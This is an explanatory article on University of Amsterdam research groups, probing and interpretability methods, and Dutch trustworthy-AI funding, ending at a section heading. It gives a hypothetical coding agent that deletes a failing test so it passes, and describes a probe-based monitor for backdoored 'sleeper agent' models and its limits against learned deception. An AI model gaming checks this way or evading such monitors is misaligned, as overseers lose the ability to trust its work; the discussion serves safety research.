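# University of Amsterdam machine learning and interpretability research and its bearing on AI safety

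## The Amsterdam groups and the terms needed to follow their work

The University of Amsterdam has two institutes that do research on machine learning, in which programs learn from data. The Informatics Institute covers general learning methods, computer vision and causality. The Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) covers language. Researchers at the ILLC have studied how neural language models work internally since the mid-2010s, and researchers at the Informatics Institute have built methods for recovering causes from images. Both lines of work bear on AI safety, though most of this research began for other reasons. Since about 2022, a few doctoral students and an AI safety student group have also worked on alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

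### The Informatics Institute

The Amsterdam Machine Learning Lab, or AMLab, became known for general-purpose tools. It produced Adam, a widely used procedure for training neural networks, and the variational autoencoder, an early and influential kind of generative model. AMLab has six faculty members: Jan-Willem van de Meent, who directs it, Max Welling, Herke van Hoof, Erik Bekkers, Christian Naesseth and Sara Magliacane. The University of Amsterdam's award notice, *Dutch AI Award for Max Welling* (2026), lists Welling as head of the lab, which is probably out of date. Welling also co-founded CuspAI, a company that uses AI to look for new materials. In 2024 he told Innovation Origins that he spent one day a week at the university and four at the company.

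The University of Amsterdam's *Amsterdam Machine Learning Lab* (AMLab) sorts its research under three questions: how to handle uncertainty, how to build geometry and physics into a model, and how to uncover causal relations. Safety is not one of them, and the lab's 2026 opening for an assistant professor is in AI for science. On an undated AMLab staff list, one of 26 doctoral students, Rajeev Verma, gives AI safety as a topic. The listed topics are only a rough guide, though. Leon Lang, now an alumnus, is listed under geometric deep learning and information theory but also wrote about how AI systems learn from human feedback.

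Eric Nalisnick, who supervised Verma and four others on that list, has left for Johns Hopkins University. Magliacane joined AMLab in 2020 and leads its causality team. Saarland University (2026) announced in February that it had appointed her professor of machine learning. She was still recruiting for AMLab three weeks later, when Magliacane (2026), in *[Jobs] 2 PhD Positions at U Amsterdam on Learning Causally Grounded Concepts* advertised two doctoral positions in her team there, funded by NWO, the Dutch research council. The team works on causal representation learning, the task of learning a system's underlying causal variables from raw data such as images. For instance, a program given a video of a room would have to work out that there is a lamp, a switch and a door, and which of them affects which.

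Efstratios Gavves, an associate professor, approaches the same problem from computer vision and robotics, and has worked on causal representation learning since 2021. He describes the goal as AI that understands and acts in the physical world, which he calls "Embodied General Intelligence" and "Cyberphysical AI", and does not mention safety. He is also scientific director of QUVA, one of the two company-funded labs that recur in this history.

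QUVA grew out of the American chip maker Qualcomm's 2014 purchase of Euvision, a start-up from the university, and opened as a joint lab in 2015. Qualcomm (2020) says it left the lab free to develop its own research, and it renewed its support that year for five more years. That term has ended, but the VIS Lab, the institute's computer vision group, still houses QUVA, along with three similar partnerships with companies and a cancer hospital. The research suits a maker of phone chips fairly well. *QUVA Lab*, a page from the national Innovation Centre for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), lists the main themes as video understanding, adaptable models and learning methods that take account of the hardware. It also includes causality, and the lab's publications include work on causal representations by Phillip Lippe, then a doctoral student, and Magliacane.

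The other lab, Delta, is a partnership with the German engineering company Bosch. It opened in 2017 with places for ten doctoral students and postdocs. Delta Lab 2 succeeded it in 2022, when Bosch promised three million euros over at least four years, according to the University of Amsterdam's *UvA and Bosch continue collaboration with new research lab* (2022). Nalisnick ran the new lab from day to day; Naesseth has since taken over as manager, under van de Meent and the vision researcher Theo Gevers. Four of the ten projects listed in ICAI's *Delta Lab* concern images and 3D scenes or the uncertainty of vision systems. Another is about learning to defer, which means training a model together with a rule for when to hand a case to a human expert. This is relevant both to Bosch's work on driver assistance and to the safety concern that AI systems will act when they should have asked a human.

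ELLIS, a European network for AI research, has had an Amsterdam unit since 2019. Van de Meent directs the unit, which has more than 70 researchers. The Vrije Universiteit, the city's other large university, and CWI, the national research institute for mathematics and computer science, take part in it.

### The language groups at the ILLC

Willem (Jelle) Zuidema, an associate professor, has studied the internals of language models since 2015. According to ILLC, most of his lab's research is on interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes. The lab applies it to text, speech, models that combine images with language, and time series, and draws many of its ideas from linguistics and neuroscience. Ana Lucic, an assistant professor of interpretable machine learning, and Erman Acar, who studies explanations of AI in finance, work alongside him. The lab's undated list of doctoral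 students includes Angela van Sprang, who works on interpretability, and Oskar van der Wal, who works on social biases in language models.

Sandro Pezzelle's post is in "Responsible AI", a term closer to the vocabulary of trustworthy AI than of alignment. Pezzelle leads the Mulini Lab, where one line of research is about which parts of a model cause a given behaviour and whether those parts resemble mechanisms in people. Michael Hanna, a doctoral student whom Pezzelle supervises with Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, has done much of that work.

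Ivan Titov holds chairs in Edinburgh and Amsterdam. He does much of his work in Edinburgh, where he directs a doctoral training centre and the local ELLIS unit, and he asks prospective doctoral students to apply there. His stated interests include editing the knowledge stored in a language model without retraining it, and checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how its answer was produced. His Amsterdam group has also advertised a postdoc position whose topics include the safety and robustness of language models.

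Raquel Fernández, a full professor, leads the Dialogue Modelling Group, which studies how people and machines use language in conversation. The group lists "safety in conversational AI" among its topics. According to her University of Amsterdam staff page, she has been on extended leave at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre since April 2026 and will take no new doctoral students for the next couple of years.

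The word "alignment" has recently begun to appear in ILLC's job notices. *Assistant Professor of Natural Language Processing*, with a deadline of 7 October 2026, lists large reasoning models, AI alignment, and AI for science and research as areas of work. Earlier in the year, *Postdoctoral Researcher in Natural Language Processing* offered a three-year position in Ekaterina Shutova's group, on a European project about multilingual language processing and the alignment of language models. In such notices, "alignment" can mean overseeing systems that outperform their overseers, or simply fitting a model to its users' preferences.

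### Concepts, with examples

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After *The dogs behind the fence*, a good model gives *are* a higher probability than *is*, even though the nearest noun, *fence*, is singular. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every position in the text can use information from the positions before it.

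At each layer, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state, or activation, for every position in the text. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. If each word counts as one token, the five words about the dogs give 60 hidden states, or 46,080 numbers. The information that the subject is plural is somewhere in those numbers.

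Attention is the step that moves information between positions. The layer uses the hidden states to compute a query vector *q_i* for the current position *i*, and a key vector *k_j* and a value vector *v_j* for each position *j* up to and including *i*. The weight on position *j* is proportional to exp(*q_i* · *k_j* / √*d*), where *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the weights sum to one. The layer then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, each called an attention head. At *fence*, one head might put 0.8 of its weight on *dogs*, which brings the information that the subject is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

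Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally and why it gives a particular output. For example, a researcher might investigate where GPT-2 represents whether a subject is singular or plural, and whether it uses that information to choose the verb form. Only counting how often GPT-2 picks the right form would be ordinary testing.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and 12 feed-forward blocks that process each position separately. Its circuit for verb agreement might consist of three of those heads and two of the blocks, with the rest contributing little.

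To test such a claim, researchers need an intervention, which means changing one variable from outside to see what depends on it. They can run the model on *The dog behind the fence*, copy the hidden state at *dog* from some layer, and paste it over the state at *dogs* in the plural sentence. If the prediction changes from *are* to *is*, something in that state matters to the choice of verb. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information there, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Magliacane and Gavves use "intervention" in an older sense, for a change to the system that produced the data, such as flipping a switch while a camera records what else changes.

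Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to score highly on a reward learned from people's judgements. In the common version, people see two answers to the same request, A and B, and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that the probability that someone prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should pick A about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers earn higher scores. The scores reflect people's judgements, which are based only on what they can see.

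Alignment problems start in that gap. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. The company can catch this by reading the change. Such behavior is much harder to catch when the agent writes more code than anyone can read, or code too advanced for its reviewers to follow, and this harder case distinguishes alignment from ordinary quality control.

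Fairness concerns whether a system treats groups of people differently without good reason. Suppose a program that screens job applications rejects 30% of qualified women but 15% of qualified men. It fails one common test, which requires equal error rates, but could still pass another, which requires only that it invite the same share of all women as of all men. A claim that a system is fair is therefore unclear unless it specifies the test.

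Trustworthy AI is the policy and funding term for AI that is fair, explainable, robust, private and accountable, and Dutch and European funding programmes have made it the usual heading for such work. For a program that reads hospital scans, it would mean equal accuracy across groups of patients, some indication of which part of the scan led to the diagnosis, results that hold up on a different scanner, protection of patients' records, and a person who answers for mistakes. These properties are worth having, but researchers can work on them without asking what a very capable system would do when its overseers cannot check its work, so a university can have a large programme in trustworthy AI and very little in alignment.

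### Three ways research can bear on safety

Almost any work on neural networks can claim some relevance to safety, so it helps to ask what kind of relevance it has.

Some researchers state safety as an aim. Magliacane names it as a goal of her work on causality, alongside robustness and generalization, and her 2026 notice for doctoral students lists "verifiably safe reinforcement learning" among the possible applications. A stated aim is easy to check, but it takes little effort to write, and researchers who need grants have reasons to include one. It is more convincing when the experiments or theorems deal directly with a safety problem.

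Safety researchers also use methods from research that has no such aim. The most likely Amsterdam example is the diagnostic classifier, or probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's hidden states. Zuidema's lab proposed it in 2016 to study how networks handle the structure of language. A safety team that trains a probe to detect deception is using the same method for a different purpose. Amsterdam's share of the credit is less clear, since ILLC itself notes that two other papers proposed very similar ideas at about the same time, and that the name "probing" comes from one of them.

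Safety researchers could use some other results but have not yet done so. For example, a method that recovers separate causes from video might one day help an overseer check what a robot's network has learned about the room it is in, but its relevance to safety is untested until someone tries it on a system that matters. Much of the causal work starts out in this category, including some papers that name safety as a goal but have found no users. When a paper's stated aim and its actual use differ, the use is better evidence of a contribution to safety, while the aim is more useful for judging whether the researchers had taken up safety as an agenda.

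## Reading the hidden states of recurrent networks, 2016–2019

The diagnostic classifier came out of an old dispute in linguistics and cognitive science over whether neural networks can handle nested structure, such as a phrase inside a phrase. Ordinary sentences are a poor test because their meaning seldom reduces to a single checkable value. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, therefore trained networks on arithmetic. Their artificial language has words for the whole numbers from −10 to 10, for plus and minus, and for brackets. The meaning of an expression is the number it evaluates to.

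Most of the interest lay in recurrent networks, the usual choice for language before transformers. A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and has a single hidden state, which it recomputes at each step from the new word and the previous state. Anything it will need later has to be somewhere in that vector. The type that did best was the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, here with a hidden state of only 15 numbers. Its update is

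*h_t* = *z_t* ⊙ *h_{t−1}* + (1 − *z_t*) ⊙ *h̃_t*

where *h̃_t* is a candidate for the new state, ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and the gate *z_t* has entries between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state stays.

### Two ways to do a sum

The researchers described two procedures that a network might use. One of them, the recursive procedure, works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the result so far and the pending operator, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and uses the operator to combine the stored result with the bracket's result.

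The cumulative procedure (called "incremental" in the 2016 paper) keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. The current mode determines whether to add or subtract. A minus sign flips the mode, and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket stores the current mode, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

Take ( 9 − ( 2 + 3 ) ), whose answer is 4:

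| Symbol read | Recursive result | Cumulative total | Cumulative mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | add |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | add |
| − | 9 | 9 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 9 | subtract |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | subtract |
| + | 2 | 7 | subtract |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | subtract |
| ) | 4 | 4 | subtract |
| ) | 4 | 4 | add |

Both procedures end at 4, so a correct answer doesn't show which one a network uses, but their intermediate results differ. After the network reads the 2, its hidden state should encode 2 if it uses the recursive procedure and 7 if it uses the cumulative one.

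To find out which, the researchers froze the trained network, ran it on many expressions and recorded the hidden state after every symbol. They labelled each state with the value that one of the procedures prescribes at that point, and fitted a linear model, *w* · *h_t* + *b*, called the diagnostic classifier, to predict the label. They made it linear because a more powerful model might have done the arithmetic itself instead of reading out a value already present in the hidden state.

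### The journal version

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema extended the experiments in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in April 2018. They trained 20 GRUs and 20 simpler recurrent networks without gates. The training set had 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers), and the tests included lengths the networks had not seen, up to nine numbers. Most of the GRUs did reasonably well, with an error that grew slowly with length. Three of the simpler networks had learned nothing about the structure of the expressions, and it was unclear whether the other 17 had.

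They also trained eight networks that were given the bracket structure, and six of these correctly identified the larger of two expressions 98–99% of the time. Since these networks represented every phrase with two numbers, the researchers could plot each step of the computation and see how it worked. Plots of the GRU's 15 numbers gave only hints of how it worked. For example, two units jumped whenever the mode changed, but that did not establish that the network was computing the mode.

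The diagnostic classifiers gave clearer evidence about the best GRU. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and prescribed values was 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive result. A classifier for the mode was right 98–100% of the time on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% of the time at nine. The gap between the two correlations is more informative than either alone, because a classifier flexible enough to extract anything from the states should have done well on both.

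The match was not exact. The predicted total drifted at every symbol, including those where the procedure leaves it unchanged, so the network probably combined information more gradually. Right-branching expressions, such as ( 1 − ( 2 − ( 3 − 4 ) ) ), were a bigger problem. The GRU was much worse at solving them, and the cumulative classifiers fitted them badly too. The 2016 paper attributed this to the difficulty of storing many operators, but the journal version said the result does not fit the cumulative procedure. The journal version is right, because every closing bracket in a right-branching expression comes after the last number, so the stored modes are never needed. They do matter in left-branching expressions, such as ( ( ( 1 − 2 ) − 3 ) − 4 ), but the mode always returns to "add", a rule that a network could learn without storing anything. Hupkes and colleagues did not explain the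 mismatch and concluded that the GRU roughly approximates the cumulative procedure.

### Finding and correcting an agreement error

Nobody had built a practical system on nested sums, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model of real language. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and a third student worked with Hupkes and Zuidema to try it on an existing English language model. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory cell beside its hidden state and gates that regulate both.

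The Amsterdam group wanted to know how the model stores whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. This is hardest when a noun of the other number, which linguists call an attractor, comes in between, as *fence* does in *The dogs behind the fence*. The test set contained 41 sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, plus nine nonsense variants of each, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. The model gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones. Both figures were about three percentage points lower than those the model's developers had published, and the group could not explain the gap.

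They took 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, and trained one probe on each of ten parts of the network (the hidden state, memory cell and three gates of each layer) to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The probe on the upper layer's memory cell did best. It was right 91% of the time on sentences where the model went on to choose the correct verb, and 65% of the time where the model did not.

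To find where in the sentence the errors arose, the researchers trained a separate probe for each position from subject to verb and tested every probe at every position, a technique from neuroscience. In sentences the model handled correctly, probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked at one another's positions, but the probe trained at the subject did not work well at other positions. The model therefore seemed to represent the subject's grammatical number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form afterwards.

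In sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before any attractor appeared, so part of the problem was that the model had encoded the subject badly. After the attractor, accuracy fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the information was lost. But a probe choosing between two options would score near chance if the information were simply missing, so the states more likely held the attractor's number instead, unless the drop was noise in a small test set.

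Knowing where the errors began, the researchers tried to correct them. They ran the model as far as the subject, stopped it, and applied the probes to the hidden state and memory cell of each layer. They then changed each vector *h* by the rule

*h*′ = *h* − *η* ∂*E*/∂*h*, with *η* = 0.5

where *E* measures how far the probe's prediction was from the correct number. Suppose the probe is a logistic classifier with weights *w*, which gives probability *p* that the subject is plural, and let *y* be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. With the usual error function, the rule becomes *h*′ = *h* + *η*(*y* − *p*)*w*. If the subject is plural and the probe gives only *p* = 0.3, the state moves by 0.35*w*. If the probe is already nearly right, the state hardly moves. The model then carried on with the rest of the sentence as normal.

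Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. In *An official estimate issued in 2003*, for example, the model had scored *suggest* slightly higher than *suggests*, but after the change it scored *suggests* clearly higher. The scores of the words in between barely changed. The effect on the probes' readings lasted through the sentence and spread to the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly.

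The gain of 7.3 percentage points on the 41 original sentences amounts to only about three sentences. The nonsense set gives firmer evidence, with about 18 more correct out of 369, though all 369 sentences derive from the same 41 patterns. The procedure also needs someone to supply the correct grammatical number for every sentence, so it could not have improved the model on new text. It is better treated as an experiment. Pushing the state in the direction the probe had found changed which verb the model preferred, so the model's choice depended on something in that direction.

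### The resemblance to steering

Researchers now often change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs, which they call activation steering. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the operation as *h*′ = *h* + *αv*. The direction *v* is often the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of behaviour, such as refusing a request and complying with it. It can also be the weight vector of a linear probe, in which case the operation has the same form as the 2018 correction. A developer who steers a model sets one strength, *α*, and applies it to any input, whereas the Amsterdam group computed the size and sign of each change from the correct answer.

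Barez and colleagues credit the 2018 paper as the first to show that a trained probe can steer a model's behaviour, and they describe later methods for removing information with probes as extensions of it. The lab has a weaker claim to priority for probing itself, since none of its papers are among the seven works that Barez and colleagues name as having made probing popular. The paper's method is similar to steering vectors, but that is not evidence that the people who developed those vectors started from the Amsterdam work.

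### The BlackboxNLP workshops

*Under the Hood* won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which took place in October 2018 alongside a major language-processing conference. The workshop received 75 submissions and more than 600 people signed up, according to *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019). Jaap Jumelet and Hupkes had another paper there, on words like *any*, which English allows in *I did not eat any cookies* but not in *I ate any cookies*. The language model they tested could detect where such words may appear, but did so less well when the word that permits them, such as *not*, was further away.

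Hupkes was one of the four organisers of the second BlackboxNLP workshop, held in Florence in 2019. They accepted 29 full papers (ACL, *The BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, 2019). Hupkes or Zuidema co-wrote three of them. Two examined whether networks learn rules they can recombine, and the third compared language models with brain activity. The organisers invited ideas from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience, and did not mention safety. Hupkes's doctoral thesis (2020), defended under Zuidema and Rens Bod, has a similar emphasis, and its introduction discusses neural networks as explanatory models.

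### What a probe can show

Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman gave an early warning about probes at the first workshop. They found, as Alishahi and colleagues recount, that probes could identify parts of speech quite accurately from the hidden states of an untrained network with random weights. Those states still depend on which words are nearby, and the probe can learn the rest. Hupkes and colleagues had already raised a similar concern, that a complex classifier might infer features that the network itself does not use.

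Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this worry. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so *dog* might always be tag 17. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

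A linear probe on hidden states from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was about as accurate on real tags, but it could have memorised nearly everything. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. These results support the Amsterdam group's choice of a linear classifier, although linear probes also memorise a good deal.

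*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned control tasks. It introduced a probe that obtains the label by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which suggested it was unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states cannot help a probe predict a control task's random labels. If they do help, a good control score partly reflects the model, and selectivity understates the probe's value. In 2020, Elena Voita and Titov proposed measuring how easily a probe can extract a property, taking into account both its accuracy and how complex it has to be. Barez and colleagues recommend using this measure alongside control tasks.

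All of these checks concern whether the information is in the hidden states or the probe has supplied it. Even a perfectly selective probe could find something that the model computed and never used again. An intervention is the only one of these methods that addresses this, and ILLC now presents the 2018 experiment as a way to check whether probing results reflect the model's actual mechanism. Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a complementary test in 2021, called amnesic probing, which takes information out. For a probe with direction *w*, it replaces *h* with

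*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

so that nothing remains along *w*, and then measures how much worse the model does.

Interventions have weaknesses too. Removing information may have no visible effect if the model holds a second copy, and a removal that does have an effect may also have damaged something else. A push like the one in *Under the Hood* can change several features at once, or work by a route the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the model produces that behaviour. The search for circuits, which became the main approach in the 2020s, aims to provide that explanation.

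In November 2026, they judged that probing alone does not count as mechanistic interpretability. They consider probes suitable for establishing that information is present, comparing layers and suggesting hypotheses to test by intervention. They advise against using probes to claim that a model relies on a property or to judge whether a model is safe.

Researchers still use control tasks, now on much larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, with an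 average AUROC gain of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure.

For some safety purposes, it is enough to know that a model's hidden states contain the relevant information. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 2024 detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its developers took the average difference between hidden states for pairs of prompts, such as one where the assistant answers yes to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and one where it answers no. Scoring new prompts along that direction identified the triggered ones with an AUROC above 99%, although the developers had used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Such a monitor doesn't need to explain how the model produces the behaviour. But researchers had deliberately trained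 this behaviour into the models, and it changed the hidden states so much that many directions would have revealed it. A probe may do much worse on deception that a model has learned on its own.

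## Fairness and trustworthy AI become the funded programme, 2018–2026

In April 2018, the University of Amsterdam and the Vrije Universiteit (VU) founded the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI) with business and government. This national network includes the QUVA and Delta labs. Its director, Maarten de Rijke, is a professor of information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Over the next four years, Amsterdam researchers also won places in five programmes on AI described as responsible, trustworthy or human-centred.

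| Programme | Period | Budget | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic AI Lab | from 2020 | €2.8 million at the start | inequality in a city |
| Hybrid Intelligence | 2020–2029 | about €20 million | AI that works with people |
| InDeep | 2021–2026 | €2 million | interpretability for text, speech and music |
| ROBUST | ten years, begun in 2022 | €87.3 million | trustworthy AI with companies and public bodies |
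| AlgoSoc | ten years, awarded in 2022 | €21.3 million | public values in automated decisions |

The budgets add up to about €133 million, but the University of Amsterdam gets only part of that. Four of the five budgets go to consortia of five or more institutions, and ROBUST's total includes contributions from companies and other partners.

### Labs that partners pay for

ICAI's first new lab was a partnership with Ahold Delhaize, owner of the Albert Heijn supermarkets and the web shop bol.com. At the launch, the University of Amsterdam (2018) said seven doctoral students would study "socially responsible algorithms" for recommending products, and transparent AI for managing the flow of goods. The company's deputy chief executive also hoped to use local weather to keep shelves stocked. De Rijke said ICAI's mission was to attract talented researchers and link them with business.

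Later labs follow the same model. According to ICAI's *Research Labs*, a lab runs for five years and has at least five doctoral students, who work on topics that the sponsor and the university choose together. The sponsor ideally supplies data and must employ people who can use the results. Students therefore work on real problems, and their results have a good chance of being used, but every topic needs a sponsor who wants it. A supermarket has a clear reason to pay for research on recommendations, but much less reason to pay for research on whether a future AI system would deceive its overseers.

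By its eighth anniversary, ICAI had launched 60 labs with 160 partners, created places for 670 doctoral students and helped attract more than €300 million (ICAI, 2026). The labs work on subjects including cancer, energy grids, policing and farming, and ICAI lists none with "alignment" in its name.

The Civic AI Lab is the ICAI lab most directly concerned with fairness. *Municipality, VU and UvA open lab for social AI* (University of Amsterdam, 2020) reports that the city promised €400,000 over four years, the VU €900,000 and the University of Amsterdam €1.5 million. The Interior Ministry had joined by the time the lab opened in December 2020. Five doctoral students were to study education, welfare, the environment, mobility and health. One project combines data on births and youth healthcare to find early predictors of health problems, and another models how to divide money fairly among pupils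 and schools. The lab's director, Sennay Ghebreab, wanted to develop AI that reveals unequal opportunities and helps reduce them.

ROBUST, which De Rijke also leads, applies ICAI's model on a larger scale. NWO, the research council, agreed in 2021 to contribute €25 million, and the University of Amsterdam's *UvA-led consortium wins NWO support for long-term programme on trustworthy AI* (2021) put the planned budget at more than €95 million. By January 2023 the total had fallen to €87.3 million, including €7.5 million from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, according to the university's *Total project budget of over 87 million, including 17 new labs* (2023). NWO and the ministry cover at most €32.5 million of this, so companies, universities and other partners provide most of the money. The programme funds 17 new ICAI labs and 170 doctoral students, half of them starting five years after the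 others.

The programme's stated aim is to make AI trustworthy enough for wide use, and each lab's research should also serve the United Nations' development goals, such as reducing poverty and inequality. ICAI's *LTP Robust Program Dimensions* (2024) explains what "trustworthy" means here. It starts from a definition familiar from European policy, in which trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and it assigns ROBUST only the last of these. People can come to trust a system because someone has explained its inner workings, or because someone has shown that it meets certain guarantees. ROBUST seeks guarantees on five points:

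- accuracy, with a clear account of where the system is meant to work
- reliability, including equal treatment of groups defined by sensitive attributes such as ethnicity
- repeatable results, with records that an auditor can follow
- resilience to adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to fool the system) and to distributional shifts, where the data in use differ from the training data
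- safety, "including privacy-preserving machine learning"

The text gives privacy as its only example of safety and does not mention alignment, loss of control or catastrophic risk. Its point about resilience is relevant to alignment, because a model that behaves well in training may behave differently in new situations. But all five guarantees assume that someone can identify the right output and check whether the system produced it. Doctors can usually do this for a hospital scan, even if only later, but the overseers of a very capable system might not be able to.

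### People in the loop

Hybrid Intelligence's language comes closest to that of AI alignment. Frank van Harmelen of the VU leads it, and its researchers come from Amsterdam's two universities, Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Its funding comes from Gravitation, a Dutch government scheme that supports large consortia for ten years. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) puts the award at €19 million, and Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* puts it at €20 million. De Rijke and Max Welling were the principal investigators from the University of Amsterdam. Van Harmelen's slides, *Hybrid Intelligence*, list 50 faculty members and successive groups of 30, 20 and 25 doctoral students and postdocs, the last for 2025–2028.

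The consortium wants AI that strengthens human intelligence instead of replacing it. In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) say such systems should be able to collaborate, adapt, behave responsibly and explain themselves. Some of the agenda's phrases could have come from a paper on alignment. The researchers write that "we do not want to be ruled by machines and their decisions", warn of "potentially catastrophic consequences", and complain of a "lack of alignment with human values".

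In context, the last two phrases have a narrower meaning. The catastrophe would come from people overestimating a system that is good at one thing and giving it a task beyond its competence. The lack of alignment refers to fake news, Facebook messages that led to ethnic and religious violence, and the manipulation of elections. To guard against overconfidence in narrow systems, Akata and colleagues recommend keeping human experts in the loop. This is sensible when the expert knows more than the machine but works less well when the machine is more capable, a case the agenda does not address.

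Its discussion of adaptive systems is more useful for alignment. A system that goes on learning after its release can learn something unsafe, so Akata and colleagues want limits on how it adapts. Designers could put the limits into the reward, write them as explicit rules, or restrict what the system tries out while it learns. With the first method, for example, they might train the system to maximise

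*r* − *λc*

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *c* measures how badly an action breaks a rule, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. A system trained this way still gains by breaking the rule whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. An explicit rule can forbid the action outright, but it covers only the cases that its authors foresaw.

Several projects in the programme use "alignment" in something like its technical sense. Utrecht University describes one on verifying that a system's behaviour is aligned with legal and moral considerations. *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* is about identifying people's values and working out which ones they put first. This has to happen before anyone can build agents that respect those values.

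Erman Acar of the ILLC and a co-author ran a small experiment similar to RLHF, in which they trained agents to cooperate in a game. Some agents learned from the game score alone, some from rewards that people gave for cooperation, and some from examples of people cooperating. According to van Harmelen's summary, human rewards worked best, followed by the examples and then the game score. People could see whether the agents were cooperating, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent only appears to cooperate.

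Much of the applied work has more immediate aims. Dalibor Vasilic, a plastic surgeon in Rotterdam, told the researchers that a new robotic microscope could not predict what the surgeon would do next, so the surgeon had to adapt to the machine. Van Harmelen presents this as a problem for hybrid intelligence to solve. Solving this requires a machine to infer what its user intends, which is part of alignment, but the surgeon can see at once when the microscope gets it wrong.

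AlgoSoc (Public Values in the Algorithmic Society) studies the institutions that use AI. Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology, and Claes de Vreese, a professor of AI and society, lead it from the University of Amsterdam, with partners in Utrecht, Rotterdam, Tilburg and Delft. It too has a ten-year Gravitation grant. The University of Amsterdam's *Millions in funding allocated to research into the algorithmic society* (2022) announced the grant as money for safeguarding public values and human rights. The programme formally began in November 2023. Its lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists study automated decisions in justice, health and the media, and are to propose ways of governing them.

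AlgoSoc's *Public Values in the Algorithmic Society* warns of "unprecedented shifts in decision-making power" as institutions delegate decisions to automated systems. The worry is that citizens, judges or doctors will lose control, though the organisation that runs the system may have as much control as before. The programme text does not mention alignment or catastrophic risk, but some of its questions, such as who may hand a decision to a machine and what a human reviewer needs to overrule it, would still matter for much more capable AI. In October 2025, for instance, Isabella Banks and Jacqueline Kernahan wrote for AlgoSoc about how to design a fair "human-in-the-loop".

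### A smaller grant for interpretability

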